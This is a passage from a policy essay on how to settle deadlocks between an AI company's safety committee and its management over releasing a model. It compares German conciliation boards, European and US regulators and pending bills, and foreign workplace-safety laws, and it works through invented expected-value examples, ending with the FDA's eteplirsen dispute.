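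In an early case about ChatGPT, Hamburg's labour court refused a works council's request in January 2024 to stop a company from letting staff use it. Employees used ChatGPT in a browser with private accounts. The company couldn't see what they typed, so the court found no monitoring by the employer. It also treated the company's AI guidelines as instructions about how to do the job, which don't require the council's consent.

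The council would have had a much stronger case if the company had bought the accounts and been able to read the usage logs, because the council's rights depended on whether the employer could monitor its staff. Under the Act, the council could not have claimed co-determination on the ground that ChatGPT was dangerous to anyone else.

### How often employers and councils use it

Conciliation boards seem to be rare. *Partizipationsformen und Konfliktmanagement im Betrieb* (Fulda and Lesch, 2023) analyses responses from personnel managers at 753 companies with at least five employees, surveyed in spring 2022 by the employer-funded German Economic Institute. The managers classed 90 works councils as assertive, meaning that they used their legal rights to the full, and 144 as less assertive.

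Among companies with assertive councils, 15.9% had settled a conflict through a conciliation board in the previous two years, compared with 2.8% of the others. These shares amount to about 14 and four companies, so the exact percentages don't mean much. Fulda and Lesch's summary gives a combined figure of one company in eleven, although the two groups together come to about 8%. They also cite a survey from 2000, with nearly 400 responses from works councils, personnel managers and business owners in three industries, in which only 2% of conflicts had needed a board or a court.

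One explanation is that the board has most of its effect without meeting. If both sides know roughly what it would decide, they can agree on that themselves and avoid months of bad feeling. But some councils may also not use the board because they are weak, badly advised or on good terms with management. In 22.7% of companies with assertive councils, some conflicts stayed unresolved, so even a council that knows its rights doesn't always get a settlement.

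Works councils can use both the board and the labour courts, according to a practical guide from the Hans-Böckler-Stiftung, a foundation close to the trade unions. Courts were the more common route. Among companies with assertive councils, 21.6% had settled a conflict in court, Fulda and Lesch report. They warn that the direction of causation is unclear, because a council may become assertive after conflicts have already escalated.

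An AI company would also want to know whether co-determination slows down new technology. Stettes (2024) used the same 2022 survey and found no significant difference between companies with and without co-determination in the number of digital technologies they had newly introduced. This is mildly reassuring, but a count of technologies is weak evidence about how long each one was delayed.

The surveys don't measure the length of proceedings, so the legal deadlines are the best guide. If the invented company had to ask a German court to appoint a chair on day 1, it could expect a decision around day 15 and would have one by day 29. An appeal could be filed as late as day 43. The board has no deadline beyond a duty to act "without delay", and it would probably not have met by day 31, when the default rule took effect.

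A standing board avoids most of this delay. The Works Constitution Act lets an employer and a works council set one up by agreement before any dispute arises. If the hypothetical company already had a chair and six members with security clearance, they could meet in the first week and vote in the second or third, about as quickly as a board of directors could.

### Three members a side and a chair

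At the invented company, management and the committee each appoint three board members to settle whether access should be restricted for 30 or 90 days. The chair does not take part in the first vote, which splits three to three on either proposal.

The second vote has seven voters, so four votes win. The chair privately thinks 55 days is about right. Management's 30 days is 25 days from that and the committee's 90 is 35 days from it, so the chair would rather vote with management. A committee that suspects this can reduce its demand to 75 days, which is only 20 days from 55. Management then has to move to something like 40. Each side keeps moving as long as the other might win the chair's vote, and they end up at or near 55.

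Unlike the parties in final-offer arbitration, the two sides can revise their proposals between votes. Chairs also often speak to each side separately and hint at what they would support. The hints reduce uncertainty about the chair's view, which gives each side less reason to hold out.

The chair has only one of the seven votes, so at least three other members must agree to 55 days. If the committee's members insist on 90, the chair can turn to management's members, who will accept 55 to avoid a longer period. The committee would then have no say over the other terms, such as who counts as a vetted user. Each side therefore has a reason to reach an agreement with the chair before the other does.

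A better compromise may make the release date depend on a test result. Suppose the dispute is about whether a new filter works. The chair proposes that an outside laboratory test it by day 30. General release follows immediately if the filter passes, and restricted access continues until day 90 if it fails.

Management believes the filter has an 80% chance of passing, so it expects 0.8 × 30 + 0.2 × 90 = 42 days of restricted access. The committee puts the chance at 30% and expects 0.3 × 30 + 0.7 × 90 = 72 days. Each side prefers the number it expects to the chair's 55 days, so both can vote for the proposal because they disagree about the filter. One side will be disappointed, but a test will decide the result instead of bargaining skill.

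This needs a laboratory that both sides trust, a pass mark that they set in advance, and a default in case the laboratory is late. Continuing restricted access is the obvious default, since otherwise management would benefit from sending the filter late.

When the only question is whether to release at all, the chair decides alone in practice, so the chance of a mistake is the chance that the chair is mistaken. The table uses the same invented probabilities as for the board of directors: an independent voter favours lifting a mistaken block 80% of the time and a sound one 30%.

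| Who decides | Chance of lifting a mistaken block | Chance of lifting a sound block |
|---|---|---|
| Two thirds of nine directors, three of them certain to back management | 51% | 3% |
| Conciliation board with one neutral chair | 80% | 30% |
| Conciliation board with three neutrals | 90% | 22% |

A single chair corrects far more mistaken blocks than the directors would, but is ten times as likely to release a model that the committee was right to stop. Three neutral members would do better on both measures, provided they judged independently. The board would then have nine members, and two of the three neutrals could form a majority with either side. This loses much of the advantage of needing fewer neutral experts, and a 22% chance of wrongly releasing a model is still high if the harm would be disastrous. A good chair might judge better than a typical director, but would have to be much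 better to match the directors' 3%.

### Who would sit on each side

A works council has a clear claim to appoint members of the conciliation board because the employees elected it and the dispute is about their working lives. But a safety committee speaks for people outside the company who never chose it. If the company's directors appointed the committee and the committee appointed three members of the board, directors loyal to the chief executive could influence both choices. The committee's membership would therefore need the same protections as under a supermajority rule.

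Employees could fill some of the committee's seats, since they know the models best. The German Act forbids anyone to punish or reward board members for serving, including in their careers, and a charter should extend this rule to researchers who testify or vote against a launch. But employees often own company stock and may be proud of the model they built, so the committee would probably do better with one employee who knows the tests and two outsiders.

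Secrecy is easier to maintain than in arbitration, because most of the people at a hearing already have access to the evidence. The Act's duty of confidentiality doesn't stop works council members from discussing business secrets before the board. An AI company would want the same exception for its safety committee, and clearance for any outsider who attends.

### Who would take the chair

German employers and works councils usually choose a labour judge as chair. Labour judges belong to a separate branch of the courts. The Federal Labour Court explains that in the lower labour courts, a professional judge sits with two lay judges, one from the employers' side and one from the employees'. A labour judge has therefore heard both sides' arguments for years before chairing a board. Section 100 of the Labour Courts Act bars the appointment of a judge who might later have to review or apply the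 board's award.

AI has no comparable profession of neutral chairs. A retired judge could run a fair hearing and draft an award that survives a challenge, but would need others to explain the safety tests. An AI researcher would understand the tests but might never have chaired a negotiation. A company could have the judge chair and give the researcher a seat without a vote, though the judge would then often vote as the researcher advised.

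Labour judges can also build a reputation as chairs, because Germany has thousands of works councils that may need one. The Hamburg case suggests that a chair who casts a deciding vote risks losing the next appointment, so an experienced chair will work hard to get a settlement before the second vote. Deadlocks over frontier models might arise only once every few years, so the parties would know little about a candidate's record, and the chair would have less reason to protect it.

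The company must also decide who appoints the chair if the two sides can't agree. An American company could draft its conciliation board as a form of arbitration, because the Federal Arbitration Act lets a court appoint an arbitrator when the parties' own method fails. Naming the chair in advance is simpler, and each side has less reason to insist on a sympathetic chair before it knows what the first dispute will be about.

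### Whether safety can be split down the middle

Fair discretion means balancing the interests of a business against those of its employees. For a bonus scheme, almost any point between the two demands is workable, and every euro one side gains comes from the other. But a half-finished safeguard may protect nobody, and a chair used to settling wage disputes might still regard 60 days as fair simply because it is halfway between 30 and 90.

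The Act's balancing test also covers only the interests of the business and its employees. A developer that copied the wording would have its conciliation board weigh the company's interests against those of its staff, and both may favour an early launch. The charter should name the people the release might harm and require the board to consider their interests, even though no board member represents them.

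German law also limits what bargaining can decide about workplace safety. Section 87 gives the works council rights only where legislation or a collective agreement has not already settled the matter. On accident prevention, the council and the employer decide how to apply the safety rules in their workplace. They can't agree to set those rules aside, and the board can't do so in an award.

An AI company could copy this arrangement. The charter would set minimum conditions that no award may weaken, such as a ban on releasing the weights of any model above a certain danger threshold or a required test of the model's safeguards. The conciliation board would decide only the additional terms, such as how long access stays restricted, which users get it and when the next test takes place. Management and the committee could safely compromise on those terms. Someone else would still have to decide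 whether a model had crossed the threshold, because compromise can't settle that question.

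## Referral to a regulator

A government regulator could decide only whether a model has crossed a danger threshold, or it could settle the whole dispute. It has no stake in the launch and doesn't need the developer to reappoint it. But as of early December 2026, no law in force in the European Union, the United Kingdom or the United States sends a deadlock between a safety committee and management to a regulator. Several proposals in Congress would let the US government stop a dangerous model, but none had become law by late November, according to *United States*, a summary by the lawyer Tam.

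Most AI safety laws so far only require developers to disclose information to the government. California, for example, makes large developers publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents. A regulator that receives such a report doesn't have to make a decision, and management can go ahead with a release while the regulator reads it. The federal FRONTIER Act would require incident reports within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in an earlier draft, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong. But even these faster reports would arrive after something had gone wrong. In a referral, the regulator has to decide before the release, and both the safety committee and management have to follow its decision.

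### What a referral procedure has to settle

As with arbitration, either side should be able to refer a dispute once talks have failed. The committee should also send its file straight to the regulator, because otherwise the people who want the release would choose what the regulator reads.

A statute could give the committee itself the right to file, so it wouldn't need a separate legal entity to represent it, as it would in arbitration. A company can't create this right alone. Its charter can commit management to obeying a regulator, but it can't oblige the regulator to rule, because an agency has only the powers that legislators give it.

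The referral file would contain the committee's written reasons and management's reply, as in a board override. It should also include all the test results, even those from runs that management considers unrepresentative. The regulator should also have access to the model, so that it can repeat a disputed test instead of choosing between two descriptions of it.

Under European merger control, companies may not complete a large merger until the European Commission clears it. The Commission normally has 25 working days for its first review, but that period starts only once the companies have submitted a complete file, so they gain nothing by holding back documents. If the hypothetical company's regulator had the same deadline and received a complete file on day 1, it would rule by about day 36, five days after the default rule takes effect.

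If the Commission misses its deadline, the merger counts as approved. The same rule would be dangerous for AI models. If the regulator missed one deadline in five, a fifth of the disputed blocks would lapse without anyone examining them, and management would benefit most when the regulator was busiest. If silence counted as refusal instead, the regulator could block a release by doing nothing and would have little reason to hurry. As a compromise, silence could extend restricted access once, by 14 days, while the head of the agency takes over the case. That would cost the invented company $280 million, a large sum for a delay it did not cause, but the cost would be capped.

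The regulator should be able to impose conditions on a release. If it could only approve or refuse, it would face the same problem as an arbitrator choosing between two final offers. It might consider refusal excessive and approve a release that needed one more safeguard.

The losing side can usually appeal to a court. American courts reviewing an agency's decision normally ask whether it was arbitrary or capricious, so a regulator that has considered the evidence and explained its decision will usually win. The greater danger is that a judge suspends a hold while hearing the appeal, which would let management release the model before the court rules. The statute should therefore keep the hold in force during an appeal and give the court a short deadline.

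### Dangerous work in Sweden, Australia and France

Labour inspectors already settle similar disputes, in which a workers' representative believes a task is dangerous, the employer wants it to continue, and the two can't agree.

Sweden gives the representative the most power. Under chapter 6, section 7 of its Work Environment Act, a safety representative can stop work that poses an immediate and serious danger to an employee's life or health. The representative must first raise the danger with the employer, and can stop the work only if the employer doesn't remove the danger. The work stays stopped until the Swedish Work Environment Authority rules. The authority can ban the work or order changes, and can back its decision with a fine.

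The representative isn't liable for losses the stoppage causes. An AI law would need the same protection, because few people would order a ten-day stoppage at the hypothetical company if management could sue them for the $200 million it would cost.

For less urgent problems, Swedish law lets the representative ask the employer for a change and go to the authority if the employer refuses or doesn't reply in time (section 6a of the same chapter). Work continues in the meantime. An AI developer could similarly hold the publication of a model's weights by default until the dispute is resolved, but allow a small update to go ahead.

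Versions of Australia's model Work Health and Safety Act apply everywhere in the country except Victoria. Under the Act, a trained health and safety representative who reasonably believes that the employer is breaking it can issue a provisional improvement notice after consulting the employer. The notice must allow at least eight days to fix the problem. The employer has seven days to ask the regulator to send an inspector, which suspends the notice. The inspector must come as soon as practicable and then confirm, change or cancel the notice. An employer that neither asks for a review nor obeys the notice commits an offence.

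Either side can ask the regulator to review the inspector's decision internally. If the reviewer doesn't change the decision within 14 days, the law treats it as confirmed. This default is much safer than the one in merger control, because an official has already looked at the case.

Australian improvement notices must concern a breach of the law. A safety committee with the same power couldn't act against a danger that no law yet covered, which is probably when a committee is most useful. Australian representatives can also tell workers to stop work if they face an immediate and serious risk, and either side can then ask an inspector to help resolve the matter.

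In France, a member of the works committee who sees a serious and imminent danger alerts the employer, who must immediately investigate with that member. If they disagree about whether the danger is real or how to end it, the whole committee must meet within 24 hours. The employer must also inform the labour inspector, who may attend. If the employer and a majority of the committee still disagree, the employer must refer the dispute to the inspector immediately.

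French labour inspectors often can't end the dispute alone. They can start the procedure for a formal notice ordering the employer to remedy the danger, or ask a judge for an urgent order. They can halt work themselves only for certain hazards, such as asbestos or falls from a height.

The alert doesn't halt the work, but employees who reasonably believe they are in serious and imminent danger can stop working without losing pay. People endangered by an AI release have no such option, because they can't withdraw from a harm such as an epidemic.

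| Country | How the dispute reaches the regulator | Default until the ruling | What the inspector can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | The representative stops the work | Work stays stopped | Ban the work, order changes or let it resume |
| Australia (improvement notice) | The employer asks for a review | The notice has no effect | Confirm, change or cancel the notice |
| France | The employer must refer it | Work may continue, but employees can leave | Start a formal notice or go to a judge |

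If a regulator took 40 days to decide the invented company's dispute, the Swedish rule would keep the model in restricted access until day 41, ten days longer than management wanted. Under the Australian rule, the model would go on general release on day 31, ten days before the decision. The same would happen under the French rule unless a judge stepped in.

None of the three laws sets a fixed deadline for the inspector's ruling. That may be tolerable for a scaffold, which an inspector can examine in an afternoon. A statute on model releases would need one, because testing whether a model can help someone make a pathogen takes far longer.

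The tests for stopping work would also need to change. A safety committee will rarely be able to claim that a danger is immediate. It is more likely to fear a 1% chance of disaster over the coming months, and an inspector applying the Swedish wording might well decide that this doesn't qualify. An AI statute should let the regulator weigh the size of a harm together with its probability.

### Who could rule on a release today

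The European Commission's AI Office comes closest to having the necessary power. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, which it does through the office. It can demand documents and test a model, including by accessing its source code. Under article 93 of the Act, the Commission can require a developer to reduce a serious risk, restrict the model's availability in the EU, or withdraw it. It can fine a developer that refuses up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also settle a case by accepting a developer's promises and making them binding.

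The EU AI Act doesn't require developers to get approval before releasing a model, and it doesn't entitle a company's safety committee to a ruling. An official panel of scientists can send the European AI Office a formal alert, and companies that build products on a model can complain about its developer. A committee member could write to the office or use its whistleblower channel, but the office would have no deadline for answering.

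The Commission's powers also apply only within the EU, so management could still release the model everywhere else. A developer could prevent this by promising in its charter to withhold the model worldwide while the office looks into a committee's complaint. Since the office has no deadline, the promise should lapse after a month or two.

The UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test models before release, but developers submit them voluntarily. The British institute cannot block a release. The commerce secretary created CAISI, and a draft bill from June would have established it in law, according to Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. President Trump's executive order of 2 June asked companies to submit their most powerful models for government testing up to 30 days before release, according to Michigan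 Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026).

A developer and its committee could agree to have one of these institutes settle a factual question, as in expert determination. The institute might refuse because it depends on developers' goodwill for access to their models, and a ruling against one company's management could make other developers less willing to cooperate.

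The US government may already have more influence over releases than its formal powers give it. The June order disclaimed any mandatory licensing, but the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the administration's actions since April amount to a licensing regime in practice. Such informal power is a poor way to settle a deadlock. Officials might persuade a company to wait, but neither the committee nor management has a right to a hearing, a deadline or written reasons.

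State attorneys general can sue, and California's has a memorandum with OpenAI that recognises the authority of OpenAI's committee. But an attorney general who thinks a release is dangerous still has to persuade a judge. On 18 November, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, published recommendations that would let the state order the immediate shutdown of a model in an emergency, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). These are still proposals, and a shutdown power is more useful after a release than before one.

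### The bills before Congress

Three federal bills would give the government power to block dangerous models. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act. Each would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department and a system for evaluating advanced models, and none would displace stronger state laws. The paper does not describe a role for a company's own safety committee in any bill.

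The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced it in July, and Trahan has since revised it. The July version would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if its actions posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Whitford's *AI transparency bill introduced in US House with narrowed preemption* (2026) reports that the secretary's emergency orders could also suspend a model's deployment.

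The bill's definitions would make this power broader than it sounds. The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion of property damage, in one incident of certain kinds. This threshold is far lower than the one OpenAI's framework sets for severe harm. The text defines an "imminent" risk as one that is "present or impending", so a safety committee worried about a 1% chance of a $100 billion disaster could plausibly argue that the risk was already present, even if the disaster was months away.

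It is less clear whether the committee would win. Under the July text, the private organisations that would assess the largest developers would treat safeguards as adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking account of the probability and size of both. This general standard is for deciding whether the company should release the model at all, but most deadlocks will be about when and on what terms to release it.

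Suppose the invented company's model would bring $5 billion of benefits, and its chance of causing a $100 billion disaster is 2% if general release comes on day 31 and 0.5% if it comes on day 91. The expected harm is $2 billion for release on day 31 and $500 million for release on day 91, so the model passes the test on either date. Waiting avoids $1.5 billion of expected harm and costs $1.2 billion, which makes the committee's plan better by $300 million. A regulator that applied only this test would still approve management's plan.

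The July text would require large developers to publish a framework explaining how they review test results before deciding whether to release a model or use it internally. The framework would also have to cover internal governance. These requirements don't include having a safety committee, and a developer could meet them by describing a process in which the chief executive decides alone.

The text's definition of deployment also leaves a gap, because it excludes giving a model to another company mainly to develop or evaluate the model. Microsoft's early trial of GPT-4 in India might have fallen under this exclusion if the companies had called it an evaluation.

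Under Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model, whether or not anyone inside the company objected. This would weaken management's position in a deadlock, since winning the internal argument would no longer be enough to release the model. But management would presumably write the application and might leave out the committee's objections. Congress could prevent this by requiring every application to include the committee's vote and reasons.

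Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three bills. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal or external use, while the other two rely on private verifiers. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the commerce secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Embedded evaluators would particularly help with referrals, because officials who had watched the tests could rule sooner than those who had to begin by reading the file.

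The commerce secretary could issue emergency halts almost immediately, but most of the bill would take effect only after 18 months, about 11 times the median lead on Epoch AI's index. In the meantime, the government could stop a model but would have few of the standards and evaluators it needed to judge one. The FRONTIER Act would also need time to take effect. Its July version gives the new under secretary 180 days to write the main rules, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act section by section* (2026).

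Congress could still add a referral procedure to the SAFE AI Act. The bill's sponsors released their draft text on 2 December, according to Targeted News Service. Two weeks earlier, one of the sponsors, Don Beyer, had asked experts for feedback in the announcement of the bill's outline (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). In the outline, the sponsors promised "strong government oversight and due process". Giving safety committees the right to call in the embedded evaluators, and giving the evaluators a deadline to answer, would fit the bill's design.

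Representative Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown of an AI system. The bill covers only systems that a company already offers to others, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), so it couldn't settle a dispute over a first release. Defying an emergency order would cost up to $20 million a day, the same amount the hypothetical company loses for each day of delay. The company would therefore lose nothing by ignoring the order unless it also faced other penalties.

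Representative Pramila Jayapal's charter plan would require federal approval before the release of high-risk systems, an independent chief safety officer who reports to the board, and a board seat for a technical safety specialist, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). Someone inside the company could therefore object to a high-risk release, and the federal government would decide whether to allow it. Jayapal has published the plan as a framework but hasn't introduced it as a bill.

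Any bill that doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in early January will have to start again. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will then control both chambers, by at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. These majorities improve the chances of a strong bill but aren't large enough to override a presidential veto on their own.

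### Dario Amodei's proposals

Some of the pressure for a government veto comes from the industry. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive called in June for mandatory testing of models for cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks. On 30 November he published a longer outline for legislation. According to Common Dreams, it includes risk assessments before companies train advanced models or use them internally, independent safety testing, and government authority to block models that fail. Independent evaluators would work inside the companies with "employee-like access".

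Amodei also proposed that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to train later ones. The delay would give researchers time to test safety and improve security, The National reports. The figures resemble those in the invented company's dispute, but the wait applies to training new models, not to selling the current one. It could still make some deadlocks less bitter. If management couldn't use the model to speed up its own research for two months, it would lose less by spending part of that time on further tests.

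Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety nonprofit, told TechCrunch that the outline's waiting periods were too short and that nothing in its proposals would stop AI progress from accelerating dramatically. Representative Greg Casar, another critic, wanted a ban on AI too powerful for humans to control. Amodei had rejected a ban or a full pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build such systems first.

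Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, agreed with many of the proposals but doubted that Anthropic would lobby for them. He pointed out that the company had promoted just one federal bill, an October draft that would have let the government block models only when catastrophic harm was imminent. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged that this draft was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and arguably made it legally harder to stop a dangerous release. The criticism is fair, and Bullock suggested an easy way to answer it. Someone could write the bill Amodei described, and Anthropic could say whether it supported it.

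Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project raised the most important objection for referral. They argued that nobody knows how to reliably identify the dangers a model might pose, so judging models one at a time is bound to fail, and companies would carry on dangerously "with a stamp of approval". A board or an arbitrator would face the same scientific problem, but customers and courts would take a government's approval more seriously. A regulator could reduce the risk of false assurance by ruling only on the committee's stated objection and declining to certify the model as safe.

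### Political pressure and leaks

A regulator is independent of the company but may not be independent of the government. All three of the main federal bills would put the new regulator in the Commerce Department, whose secretary serves in the president's cabinet. Under the FRONTIER Act's July text, the secretary also appoints the under secretary who writes the rules. In September, according to WLRN, President Trump called the claim that AI will take over and destroy the world a "hoax", so a secretary ruling on a safety committee's warning would know the president's view of such warnings.

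In February, the White House told the leader of the Utah Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to a state bill requiring large AI developers to publish safety plans. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the bill had passed a House committee without dissent and then died in the Senate.

Politicians can put pressure on companies too. In November, Nvidia reinstated Jensen Huang as chief executive 11 days after he resigned. Lau and colleagues report that Trump had lobbied the board directly. That dispute wasn't about safety, but it suggests that giving a decision to directors doesn't stop a president from trying to influence it.

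Pressure could also lead a regulator to block too many releases. An administration could hold up a model because it disliked the company's owner or wanted a rival to launch first. Written reasons and quick access to a court are the best protection against pressure either to block or to approve, since a judge who can read an official's reasons is more likely to notice when they don't fit the evidence. The EU has a milder form of this problem because its AI Office belongs to the Commission, which also wants to promote European AI and negotiates with the United States over trade.

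Referral would give more people access to dangerous test results and trade secrets. The FRONTIER Act's July text calls for secure ways to submit sensitive reports, but would also let state attorneys general opt in to receive some of them. If many did, dozens of offices could have copies. As in arbitration, the regulator's staff should read the most dangerous evidence at the developer's premises, and the regulator should publish its rulings without the dangerous details.

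### Referring hard cases to avoid blame

Once a regulator is available, both sides may find it safer to let the regulator decide. Referral lets a committee share the blame it would otherwise take for wrongly approving a model. Management may prefer referral too, because after an accident it could defend itself by pointing to the government's approval.

The FRONTIER Act's July text would give private verifiers a similar reason to list every problem they can think of. A verifier would lose its licence if models it had approved turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out. The rule rightly punishes careless approval, but a regulator reading 200 warnings may miss the important one.

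A modest increase in referrals can cause a large increase in delay. Suppose a regulator can finish 12 cases a year. If cases arrive at random and vary widely in length, a standard queueing formula gives the average time from referral to ruling:

average time = 1 / (cases it can finish per year − cases it receives per year)

With six referrals a year, the average delay is two months. With ten, it is six months, so a two-thirds increase in cases triples the delay. If the default is to hold the release, a committee could then block it for months simply by referring it to the regulator. If the default is to allow the release, the ruling would usually come too late to matter.

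Hiring more staff is the obvious remedy for delay. If ten referrals arrived each year, a regulator that could finish 18 would decide each one in about a month and a half on average. The extra evaluators would be idle for part of the year, and governments dislike paying for idle staff. Developers could pay for them instead through a fixed annual levy, like the fee for standing arbitrators.

The procedure can also discourage both sides from using referral to avoid a decision. Before either can refer a case, the committee should have to vote to block the release and management should have to reject the block in writing, so that both positions are on record. The regulator should be able to return a case within five days if the two sides haven't seriously negotiated or are arguing only about a few days of restricted access. It could also publish how many cases each company refers, since a company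 that refers every release probably has a committee that is afraid to decide.

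## Whether the deciding body can judge the technical evidence

The body that settles a deadlock will often know less about the model than the committee it may overrule, because a board or an arbitrator has a few weeks to understand evidence that the committee has studied for longer. Management's staff ran the tests and wrote the summaries, so management also controls much of what the deciding body reads. The deciding body can leave a safe model blocked or release a dangerous one. How often it makes each mistake depends on what it knows and on the question it has to answer.

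### Reviewing the model or reviewing the block

In a full review, the deciding body reconsiders from scratch whether the release is safe enough. Suppose the invented company's committee fears that the new model could help someone make a pathogen. The deciding body would have to judge whether the testers tried hard enough to bring out the model's abilities, whether a determined user could get past the filter, and what another 60 days of restricted access would achieve. That requires knowledge of both biology and machine learning, as well as access to the model, because a summary of the tests would cover only what the testers tried.

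In a review for reasonableness, the deciding body asks only whether a competent committee could have blocked the release on this evidence. It checks that the committee read the relevant results, answered management's objections and set conditions that would reduce the harm it fears. An experienced director or a retired judge could do most of this with one technical adviser. The drawback is that the deciding body will uphold many blocks it would have lifted in a full review, because competent people can disagree widely when the science is unsettled.

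A review of procedure is narrower still, covering whether the committee considered the evidence and gave everyone a hearing. Reviewers need almost no technical knowledge to judge this, but their findings reveal very little about whether the model is safe.

The charter should also say whose decision the deciding body reviews. If the body judged whether management's plan was reasonable, management would usually win, because it can nearly always find a respectable expert who supports a release.

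### When an override does more good than harm

A way to override the committee is worth having if the value of releasing the safe models it blocked exceeds the harm from releasing the dangerous ones. Suppose developers propose 1,000 releases, and 50 of the models are dangerous. The committee blocks 10% of the 950 safe models and 80% of the dangerous ones, so 95 blocks are mistaken and 40 are correct. Management contests every block. The deciding body overturns 60% of the mistaken blocks and 10% of the correct ones, which releases 57 safe models and four dangerous ones.

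If V is the cost of one wrongful block and D is the cost of one dangerous release, the override does more good than harm when

57 × V > 4 × D

or when D is less than 14.25 × V. A dangerous release must therefore cost less than about 14 wrongful blocks.

The 14.25 is the product of three ratios. There are 19 safe models for every dangerous one, the committee is an eighth as likely to block a safe model as a dangerous one, and the deciding body is six times as likely to free a safe model as a dangerous one (19 × 1/8 × 6 = 14.25). Only the last ratio measures the deciding body's competence. The table shows what happens if the deciding body still frees 60% of the safe models but gets worse at recognising dangerous ones.

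| Blocked dangerous models freed | Dangerous releases | Break-even cost of one, in wrongful blocks | Overrides that free a safe model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4 | 14 | 93% |
| 20% | 8 | 7 | 88% |
| 40% | 16 | 3.6 | 78% |
| 60% | 24 | 2.4 | 70% |

In the last row, the deciding body has no skill, since it overrides blocks on safe and dangerous models at the same rate. Yet 70% of its overrides are correct, because most of the blocked models were safe. A high share of correct overrides is therefore poor evidence of competence.

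At the invented company, a wrongful block costs $1.2 billion over the 60 disputed days. Suppose one dangerous model in ten would cause a $100 billion disaster that the block would have prevented. Releasing a dangerous model then costs $10 billion on average, or about as much as eight wrongful blocks. The override saves money only in the first row of the table. It loses money once the deciding body releases more than about 17% of the dangerous models.

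A better committee makes an override less useful. If the committee blocked 5% of safe models and 90% of dangerous ones, the break-even figure in the first row would fall from 14 to about six. With the committee unchanged, the figure would fall to about seven if 10% of all models were dangerous instead of 5%. So a deciding body that is good enough today may not be good enough for more capable models.

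The same method can help choose a standard of review. Suppose that under a reasonableness standard the deciding body approves 20% of the blocked safe models and 2% of the dangerous ones, which is 19 safe models and, on average, 0.8 dangerous ones. Full review is better if a dangerous release is less than about 12 times as bad as a wrongful block. The reasonableness standard is better if it is between 12 and 24 times as bad, and above 24 the company would do better with no override.

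Assuming one dangerous release does about as much harm as eight wrongful blocks, the hypothetical company should choose full review. But if full review would allow the release of 20% of the dangerous models instead of 10%, it would do more harm than good, and the company should choose the reasonableness standard.

These figures assume that management contests every block. If management accepts the blocks it privately agrees with, fewer dangerous models reach the deciding body and an override looks better. If it fights hardest for its most capable models, which may also be the most dangerous, an override looks worse.

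### The eteplirsen dispute

In 2016 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved a drug that its own reviewers had wanted to reject. Eteplirsen, made by Sarepta Therapeutics, is a treatment for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a fatal genetic disease that affects about one boy in 3,600. Patients' muscles make almost no dystrophin, a protein that protects muscle cells from strain. Sarepta designed the drug to help muscles make a shortened form of dystrophin in the roughly 13% of patients with a suitable mutation. *Scientific Dispute Resolution Appeal regarding Eteplirsen* (Borio, 2016), a memo by the agency's acting chief scientist, describes the dispute.

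The main trial had 12 patients. Four received a low dose, four a higher dose and four a placebo, and after 24 weeks all 12 received the drug. The trial failed on its main measure, how far the boys could walk in six minutes. The case for approval then depended on dystrophin, because the FDA can grant "accelerated approval" if a drug changes a laboratory measure in a way that is "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit to patients. The company must then study the drug further.

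Sarepta's figures depended heavily on how it measured dystrophin. It reported that after 180 weeks, 17.4% of the treated boys' muscle fibres contained dystrophin, compared with 1.1% in untreated samples. This count included fibres with however little dystrophin. When Sarepta measured the amount of dystrophin, the average was 0.93% of the normal level.

The FDA had already learned to check the data behind the company's summaries. It had three pathologists re-read images from earlier in the trial without knowing which patients had been treated, and their results were much less favourable than Sarepta's. For a second study, FDA staff watched the laboratory work. In usable samples from 12 patients, dystrophin had risen over 48 weeks by an average of about 0.3% of the normal level.

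Ellis Unger, who ran the office responsible for the review, accepted that this increase was real but thought it far too small to help anyone. Specialists had suggested that patients would need about 10% of the normal level, and the treated boys had declined about as fast as untreated ones. Unger also thought the dose was too low, and warned that children would risk infections from the tubes used to give the drug.

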